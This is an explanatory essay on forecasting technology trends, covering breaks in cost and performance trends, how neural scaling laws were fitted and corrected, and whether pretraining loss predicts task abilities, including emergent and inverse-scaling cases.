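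Whether a technology jumped ahead of its trend often depends on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message more than 2,000 years ahead of its trend. But the cable was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The atomic bomb might therefore not have shown up as a break in a database of costs like Farmer and Lafond's.

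In the survey, jumps were most common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the others. People can build one enormous ship if they are willing to lose money on it, as the owners of the *Great Eastern* did in the 1850s, but making a whole industry's costs jump is much harder. The survey's two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition errors from 2010 to 2012, contained no jump of ten years or more, though the image record was too short to be strong evidence.

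In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump may signal more fast progress, but describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should allow for a steeper slope afterward instead of only shifting the old trend line up.

### What the records leave out

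Farmer and Lafond, like Nagy and colleagues, collected whatever data they could find, so their technologies are not a random sample. The 2013 study included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which excluded any that companies abandoned sooner. Researchers also tend to publish cost curves for products that got cheaper. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* warns of a "strong sample bias" for this reason.

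Removing the 13 series without significant improvement made the sample even more favourable. The test for improvement used each technology's full record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict. A technology that improved for a decade and then reversed could therefore fail the test, and its bad forecasts would not be counted. A real forecaster at the end of that decade could not have known to exclude it. This test removed one in five of the original series, so the 5 percent chance of no fall in the worked example applies only to a technology already known to improve over the long term.

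The number of forecasts also overstates the amount of evidence. With a five-year window, a record of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts, so long records dominate the total. The 79-year record for American milk accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, and for about a fifth of the 6,391 that reach no more than 20 years ahead. Milk, aluminium, magnesium, transistors and computer memory together supply about half of the 6,391. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving each technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern. The evidence at the longest horizons still comes from few technologies, since only nine have records long enough to test a 20-year forecast even once.

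About three-quarters of the 53 series are for chemicals and metals. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end before the 1973 oil shock, which sharply raised the cost of making plastics and other products from oil. A few more years of data might have added a cluster of downward breaks.

Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times, each time with a random half of the technologies removed, and the errors grew in much the same way. This shows that no small group of products drives the result, but not whether adding technologies missing from the database would change it.

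Some flaws in the data work in the other direction. A television of 1970 was better than one of 1950, so its price understates the progress. Mixing costs with prices also adds noise. Farmer and Lafond argue that cleaner data would probably have made the forecasts more accurate. That is plausible for ordinary errors, but correcting them would not add the missing failures to the data.

All of these hindcasts also concern cost per unit, which has advantages for forecasting. It is not capped at 100 percent, and a dollar per watt, adjusted for inflation, means much the same in any year. The pooled results do not show whether measures of what a technology can do are equally predictable, and AI Impacts' survey suggests that some of them are much more prone to sudden jumps.

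### The rate depends on the definition

The figures below come from Farmer and Lafond's 66 cost series and AI Impacts' 38 trends.

| What counts as a break | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| No significant fall in cost over the whole record | 13 of 66 series (20%) |
| A jump of at least 10 years | 20 of 38 trends (53%) |
| A jump of at least 10 years, clearly outside the trend | 16 of 38 (42%) |
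| A jump of at least 100 years | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| A jump of at least 100 years, clearly outside the trend | 12 of 38 (32%) |
| A sharp change in the rate of progress | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| A clear jump of at least 100 years, in any given year | about 0.1% per trend |

32 percent of the trends jumped at some point, but the average chance of a jump in any given year is 0.1 percent. Both figures are based on the same jumps, and the first is much higher because some of the records cover thousands of years. At the yearly rate, a trend has about a 2 percent chance of such a jump in the next two decades. But most of the jumps happened after 1800, so the average over all of history is probably too low for a modern technology.

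Measuring jumps in years of progress also means that an improvement must be much larger to count as a jump in a fast-improving technology. Ten years of progress cuts the cost of wind turbines by about a third, which one good design might achieve, but it cuts the cost of transistors by more than 99 percent. A trend that is already fast can therefore speed up a lot without producing a jump by this definition.

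The number of breaks also depends on which curve the researcher extrapolates. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped more than ten years ahead of a linear or exponential trend 11 times, but it never jumped that far ahead of a hyperbola, which grows ever faster towards a fixed date. Using a hyperbola also cuts the *Great Eastern*'s lead over the trend from about 400 years to 11 or 13. But the hyperbola predicts ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. About 40 years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*, so the better-fitting curve would have given a much worse forecast.

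Whether the cost trend in space launch has broken depends on what counts as a break. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) reports that the cost of reaching orbit follows Wright's law "almost perfectly". It also reports a statistical test suggesting that, since about 2010, cost has fallen faster with each doubling of the total payload launched. This is an upward break if any change in slope counts, but not if a technology has to stop following Wright's law.

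## How neural scaling laws were fitted and corrected

Solar panels and aircraft have only one history each, so nobody can check how their costs would have changed under other conditions. Researchers can study neural scaling laws experimentally, by training hundreds of small models, varying the model size or the amount of text, and measuring pretraining loss. This avoids the main problem with Wright's law, which is that production, time and demand tend to rise together. Even so, the two best-known studies reached very different conclusions about how developers should use their computing power, and researchers took years to find out why.

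### The loss formula

To make a neural scaling law, researchers

1. fix a recipe, meaning the model's design, the source of text and the training settings
2. train models of many sizes on different amounts of text
3. measure each model's pretraining loss
4. fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model

The most popular formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a study by the AI company DeepMind:

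L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters, another name for the model's weights.
- D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

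Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the data.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and minimising the loss gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, that exponent is one half, so model size and text should grow at the same rate.

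### From bigger models to more text

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential fit in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, amount of training text and compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent, and ten times the compute cut it by about 11 percent. As compute C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of training text only as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated both exponents at about one half.

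| With 100 times the compute | Increase in model size | Increase in text |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 recipe | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| 2022 recipe | 10 times | 10 times |

Developers had followed the 2020 recipe. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had 175, 178 and 280 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The 2022 estimate was that a model of GPT-3's size needed about 3.7 trillion tokens.

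Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to estimate the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute. They did this in three ways. Taking the lowest loss that any model reached at each level of compute gave 0.50. Fixing nine compute budgets and finding the best model size for each gave 0.49. Fitting the loss formula gave 0.46.

They then trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 text collections of a standard test, although some of that text may have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set. The experiment tested an extrapolation, since Chinchilla used about 200 times as much compute as the largest of the nine budgets. But the experiment compared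 only two large models, and it tested the recommended model size rather than the exact loss.

The loss formula shows where Chinchilla's advantage came from. With the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later estimated in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), it becomes

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

For Gopher, limited model size adds 0.05 to the loss and limited training text adds 0.13, a total of 0.18 above E. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08, a total of 0.16. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that, despite this difference of only 0.02, a model with the right proportions could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

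Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it will be cheaper to run, and this departure from the ratio does not break the scaling law.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the way Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled the training step size, which controls how much the training algorithm changes the weights at each step. Developers usually shrink the step size gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, before the step size had shrunk much. Those losses were higher than shorter runs with their own schedules would have reached. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a version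 of this explanation.

It turned out to be a minor cause. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) imitated the 2020 set-up with models of up to 901 million parameters, then corrected it step by step. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured directly, before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between changes to its weights) lowered it to 0.73. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on two collections of web text.

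| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the step-size schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and step size for each model, with no shrinking schedule | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every item in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the count understated compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest. Warm-up is the start of training, when the step size grows from zero. The 2020 study used the same long warm-up for every model, so small models needed extra text just to get through it. This made the best model size seem to grow too fast with compute and the best amount of text too slowly.

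Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had counted a model's parameters without its embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each item in its vocabulary. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 100,000 other parameters has 2.3 million in total, and one with 100 million others has 122 million. The second model is therefore 1,000 times larger than the first without embeddings, but only 53 times larger with them. Leaving embeddings out also inflates the growth in compute, but this cancels only part of the error.

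To measure the effect, Pearce and Song used the 2022 loss formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes in the 2020 study. They fitted the exponent again without counting the embeddings and got 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which estimates of the constants they used. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

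The two explanations differ in emphasis partly because Pearce and Song were trying to explain 0.73, while Porian and colleagues were trying to explain 0.88. Both found that what the researchers counted mattered a lot and that learning-rate decay mattered little. Both also blame small scale, since embeddings, the last layer and a fixed warm-up matter less in large models.

The mistake did not show up as a poor fit. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 study, the best model sizes lay almost perfectly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.998 on one dataset and 0.999 on the other, and the fit was no better after all the corrections.

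### Errors in the corrected law

In the 2022 study, the fitted loss formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the study's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio its researchers used. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. They excluded five outliers from their main fit.

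They found two mistakes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and D is so large that this raises the formula's data term by about 13 percent. The researchers had also averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller number made the fitting program stop too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this.

The early stop also produced a very narrow confidence interval for the paper's model-size exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, and their own interval was roughly 50 times as wide. Their exponent was 0.51. Their formula recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, which agreed with the study's other two methods and so strengthened its main advice.

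| | 2020 fit | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for the best model size | 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Lowest possible loss, E | not in the formula | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Rate at which loss falls with compute (exponent) | 0.050 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Loss falls smoothly with scale | yes | yes | yes |

The rates in the third row are not directly comparable, because the 2020 figure describes the whole loss and the others describe only the part above E. Within four years, researchers had revised every constant, as well as the recipe for using compute, which had been wrong from the start. They still found that loss declined smoothly.

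### How far the decline extends

Kaplan and colleagues reported that their laws held across eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in model size and just over two in the amount of text. The number of transistors in a processor package has also grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 1971. However, the compute range starts with toy models, and the curve had a visible lump where the best networks went from one layer to two. The researchers left the one-layer networks out of their fit.

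The trend also shows signs of bending at high compute. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute range and got different slopes, which suggests that the best models at large scale may be even smaller than they recommended.

Fitting a curve across eight orders of magnitude is much easier than forecasting over the same range. When Porian and colleagues checked their law on a new model, its loss matched the predicted trend, but the model used only about three times as much compute as the largest runs in the fit.

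### Good fits and uncertain forecasts

Later work suggests that the errors in the two famous studies were not unusual. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many leave out details needed to reproduce their results. It includes a checklist for reporting, but concludes that no known set of steps guarantees a good fit. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) describes tests in which different fitting programs gave notably different answers from similar starting points.

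Two formulas can also fit the same runs equally well but give different predictions at larger scales. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between fits by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another.

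Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best possible fit, but a better search would not remove all of it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1 percent of the best possible score whose compute forecasts differed by a factor of 75. Forecasts of loss are much less sensitive to the choice of fit. According to the 2024 refit, using 14 times as much compute as Chinchilla, with model size and data in the right proportions, would lower the loss by only about 0.06. Fits this ambiguous can therefore still be used to forecast next year's loss, but not how much compute a given loss will take.

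Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, asked whether small training runs can predict larger ones. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the step size. With 4 random combinations of settings at each model size, no law was visible. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and with 256, the law forecast the larger model accurately. Good settings are harder to find for small models. At 4 million parameters, 8 percent of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28 percent at 134 million.

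With enough tuning, small runs can therefore predict a model about eight times larger. Predictions for even larger models were much less reliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to different samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values of E, which largely determines the prediction at large scale.

This can change a practical decision. They compared two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a steady range. One design was clearly better at the sizes they tested. The other would eventually overtake it if each design had its own E, but not if both had the same E. They could not tell from the small runs which assumption was right.

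### When one power law is not enough

A single power law cannot describe a curve whose slope changes. Ethan Caballero and colleagues therefore proposed a more flexible formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). It joins several power laws smoothly, and each join is a break. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, x is the scale, a is the limiting value and b sets the height of the curve. The break comes at x = d, and f controls how gradual it is. The quantity y − a falls as x^(−c₀) when x is well below d, where the term in brackets is close to 1, and as x^(−c₀−c₁) when x is well above d.

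*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports accurate extrapolations, usually with only a few breaks. But with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit proves little. The formula also cannot reveal a break far beyond the data. Suppose a break at d has a sharpness parameter f of 1, and the largest experiment is at a hundredth of d. If the slope changes by 0.1 at the break, y − a changes by only 0.1 percent at the largest experiment, which is too small to notice in most experiments. The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to detect from early data for the same reason.

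*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolating scaling laws is inherently uncertain and criticises methods that give only a single best curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a formula with a break to predict scores on downstream tasks, and its error was about four times as large for new model families as for new runs of familiar ones.

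The standard formula fails more predictably when training text is repeated. Its D counts every token as new, and the 2022 study warned that its results might not hold for models that go through their training text more than once. A developer who runs out of new text can keep adding compute by repeating the old text, but the model learns less from repeated text than it would from new text. The formula also implies that a larger model always has a lower loss, even with the same amount of training text. But a model that is very large for its data can start to memorise the text instead of learning general patterns, and its loss on new text then rises.

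Kaplan and colleagues allowed for this in 2020, estimating that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid a penalty. Under the 2022 recipe, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs about 216 trillion. A shortage of text could therefore bend the curve long before the loss approaches E.

### Why loss might follow a power law

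Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the gas laws, which scientists used before anyone could derive them from the motion of molecules. They hoped someone would find a similar theoretical basis for the scaling laws. Researchers have since proposed several theories, each of which explains part of the pattern.

Hoffmann and colleagues based the form of their equation on a statistical decomposition of a predictor's error into unavoidable noise, the limits of the model and the limits of its training. For simple networks and standard training methods, theory suggests that the last two shrink roughly as 1/N^0.5 and 1/D^0.5. The fitted exponents are closer to a third, so the theory supports the form of the equation but not the values of its exponents.

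Eric Michaud and colleagues developed another theory, which treats prediction as a long list of separate skills, from common ones such as spelling to rare ones such as completing a proof. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s), and a model learns the most common skills first. If it has room for n skills, its remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it lacks, which falls roughly as n^(−s). The loss therefore follows a smooth power law even though the model gains each skill suddenly. With s = 0.35, doubling the model's capacity cuts the remaining loss by about 22 percent, close to what the 2024 refit gives for doubling N.

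Yasaman Bahri, Jared Kaplan and colleagues offered a geometric explanation for why loss falls as a power of model size. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways, and a model with N parameters can divide the space of possible data into about N regions. The width of each region then shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the loss is proportional to some power p of that width, it falls as N^(−p/d), which is slower when the data vary in more ways.

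Some theorists have derived the recipe instead of fitting it to data. Porian and colleagues describe two mathematical models of simplified learning problems in which the best model size grows as C^0.5, as in the 2022 study. Both are much simpler than real language models, and the agreement could be a coincidence.

None of these theories predicts the scale at which the power law must end. In the skills theory, it continues as long as rarer skills follow the same frequency pattern, and in the geometric theory, as long as the data contain finer detail to learn. Nobody can measure in advance how far either condition holds. The only definite limit is the loss floor, E, and the estimates of 1.69 and 1.82 differ by almost as much as the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor in the 2024 refit.

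Kaplan and colleagues tried to calculate where their law would fail. Their recipe increased training text so slowly that the loss they predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at about 10^24 operations, within a factor of ten, and suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Chinchilla used more than half that much compute, and later training runs have far exceeded the estimate. The predicted limit came mostly from the mistaken recipe. If text grows as C^0.5, where C is compute, their formula for limited text predicts that loss falls as C^(−0.048). This is almost as fast as the C^(−0.050) they predicted from compute, so the contradiction nearly disappears.

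## From lower loss to useful and dangerous abilities

According to the 2024 refit, Chinchilla's pretraining loss was only about 0.02 lower than Gopher's. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Their loss formula could not be used to predict whether the gain would be 1, 7 or 20 points. Predicting the score requires a second fitted relation, from loss to performance on downstream tasks, which has proved much less dependable than the loss formula.

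One difficulty is that loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a mathematical argument, and a new model raises the probability of the correct token from 1 percent to 50 percent. The loss on that token falls by ln 50, or 3.9, but the average falls by only 0.0004. Slightly better guesses at ordinary words could lower the average a hundred times as much without making the model better at mathematics.

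### How often task scores follow loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the second relation holds. They trained no models of their own. Instead they took the results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 for models trained on several collections of text and tested on 46 established tasks. In the best case, the score y on a task follows

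y = a · e^(c·x) + b

where x is the loss on text kept out of training, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Plotted against e^(c·x), the scores then form a straight line, which a researcher can extend to larger models.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, behaved this way. The other 28 showed one of five irregular patterns:

- inverse, where scores get worse as loss falls
- nonmonotonic, where scores change direction along the way
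- noisy, where scores improve but scatter widely
- trendless
- breakthrough, where scores stay flat and then climb steeply

Some of the irregularity came from the experiments rather than the abilities. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second project, by Magnusson and colleagues, and found that three followed visibly different trends in the two projects. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, changed direction in the first project but followed a clean law in the second, which offered more answer choices per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

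The 39 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often frontier models will surprise people. Lourie and colleagues warn that the two projects may share unknown biases, and that better methods may yet make such forecasts reliable. The models were also small. The largest in the second project had 1 billion parameters, and models of that size often do little better than guessing on hard questions, which makes a trend difficult to see.

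Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. Gadre and colleagues predicted a larger model's average error over a group of tasks from runs that used a twentieth of the compute. Such a prediction is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a bigger model will be better overall, but less useful to someone who needs to know whether it can help with one particular kind of weapon.

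### Models with equal loss

Other researchers have found a tight link between loss and ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models that had reached the same loss, some with more parameters and some with more training text, and found that they performed about equally well on downstream tasks. In 2025 Mayilvahanan and colleagues extended the result to models with different architectures, training settings and ways of dividing text into tokens, as long as the training data stayed the same. In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues named this link the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and built their method on it.

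The correspondence between loss and ability is compatible with the 39 percent figure. It implies that, for given training data, ability depends on loss alone, but the curve relating the two can have any shape. Even if two models with a loss of 2.0 solve the same problems, a researcher still doesn't know what a model with a loss of 1.9 will solve. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge in the same work that these abilities can be hard to predict.

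The condition about training data is also hard to meet, because developers change their data from one model to the next. The 2025 study compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to score when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4 text. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models looked much better, scoring higher even at a worse loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

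These comparisons used the same task scores and differed only in the text on which the researchers measured loss. A likely explanation is that the code in RedPajama's training data made its models good at predicting code without making them any better at finishing a story. A developer who tracks progress on one fixed set of documents could have the same problem, because adding similar documents to the training data would lower the loss on that set more than it improved the model in general.

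### Sudden abilities

The breakthrough pattern has worried people most, because it suggests that a dangerous ability could appear without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the ability. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, after which scores rose sharply.

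Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps appeared under one of two scoring methods that give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

A simple example reproduces the effect. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model must get every one right, and it succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability p^20.

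| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps correct | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The second column rises steadily, while the third stays near zero at first and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the contrast. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model at 0.80 would have about a one-in-three chance of failing all of them, and researchers might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

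Schaeffer and colleagues were right that partial credit can reveal progress earlier, but "mirage" is too strong a word for someone who needs the whole task done. An attacker who must complete 20 steps to break into a network gets very little from a model with a per-step success rate of 0.80 and a lot from one at 0.95. The forecast also has to be precise, because an estimate of 0.95 per step, give or take 0.02, means success on the whole task could be anywhere from 23 to 54 percent. Real steps are not independent either, since a model may notice a mistake and go back, or misunderstand the task at the start and get every step wrong.

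In a follow-up, Schaeffer and colleagues found another reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. The scores depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose that, as a model grows, its probability for the right answer rises from 20 to 30 percent, but its probability for one wrong answer rises from 10 to 35 percent. Its loss on the right answer falls from 1.61 to 1.20, but it now chooses the wrong one. To forecast the score, a researcher must also forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers, and pretraining loss contains almost no information about them.

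Changing the scoring rule does not remove every jump. Du and colleagues found that scores on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a threshold, even with scores that allow for gradual improvement. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". The choice of scoring rule explains many, and probably most, of the cases from 2022, but a forecaster can't assume it will explain the next one.

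### When larger models did worse

For a while, some abilities seemed to decline with scale. McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which larger models do worse, and in 2023 they published 11 of them. In one, called hindsight neglect, each question gives the odds of a bet and its result, and the model has to answer whether the bet was worth taking. The prompt starts with worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. Small models did about as well as chance, while larger ones learned from the examples to judge a bet by its result, and so got the final question wrong.

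Most of these trends reversed. Wei and colleagues tested the 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much compute as those in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on only four. GPT-4 also did well on hindsight neglect, according to OpenAI's report, whereas its predecessors had got steadily worse at it.

A forecaster who had extended the early trend on those six tasks would have got the direction wrong. If the tasks had measured something harmful, the declining scores would have been falsely reassuring. However, the contest chose its tasks for their strange behaviour, so they can't show how common such reversals are.

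### GPT-4's coding scores

The best-known successful forecast comes from the same report. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its results on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It fitted

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α · C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. The result was close to the prediction.

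The jump disappears on the measure OpenAI chose, largely because that measure takes the logarithm of the pass rate. In the 20-step example, the pass rate is p^20, so its logarithm is 20 · ln p, which changes gradually even as the pass rate rises sharply from 1 to 36 percent.

This choice also limits the method to problems that even the smaller models solve occasionally, given enough attempts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI left out the hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group. OpenAI also reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. The method cannot predict a dangerous ability that small models never show in many thousands of attempts.

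### The case for loss as a measure of intelligence

OpenAI has since put more weight on loss itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI as a whole. He sees most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, or equivalently a good compressor, on a very large body of text.

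Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent because a token to which the model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits. The better a model predicts text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, or 1.43 bits per token. GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, or 1.10 bits. To reach the lower loss, a model has to learn regularities that GPT-3.5 missed, and in text written by people, many of those regularities reflect facts and reasoning.

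Pachocki also had practical reasons, summarised in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss covers a wide range of abilities in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark score. It might give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is one reason Pachocki wants them to use loss as one basis for shared limits on development.

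Some evidence supports this view. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate. According to 机器之心, OpenAI also found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This matters for safety because developers read the written reasoning to check what a model is doing.

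OpenAI measured these losses on a small amount of text, which *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes as coming from the company's own codebase. The comparison between C4 and RedPajama shows why this could mislead. Training on more code might lower the loss on OpenAI's code more than it improves the model elsewhere. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse at predicting the whole text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was unsure whether the published figures correct for this.

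### What later training adds

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's post two weeks later by publishing Anthropic's model losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

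To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared losses with scores on a capability index, a single number that combines results on many benchmarks. Anthropic adapted its index from one by Epoch AI. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, based on how well each model does on each benchmark. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. The table gives Kaplan's figures as 机器之心 reports them.

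| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Within each company, though, the index rose a lot while loss barely changed. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses on OpenAI's chart, although almost three years separate them.

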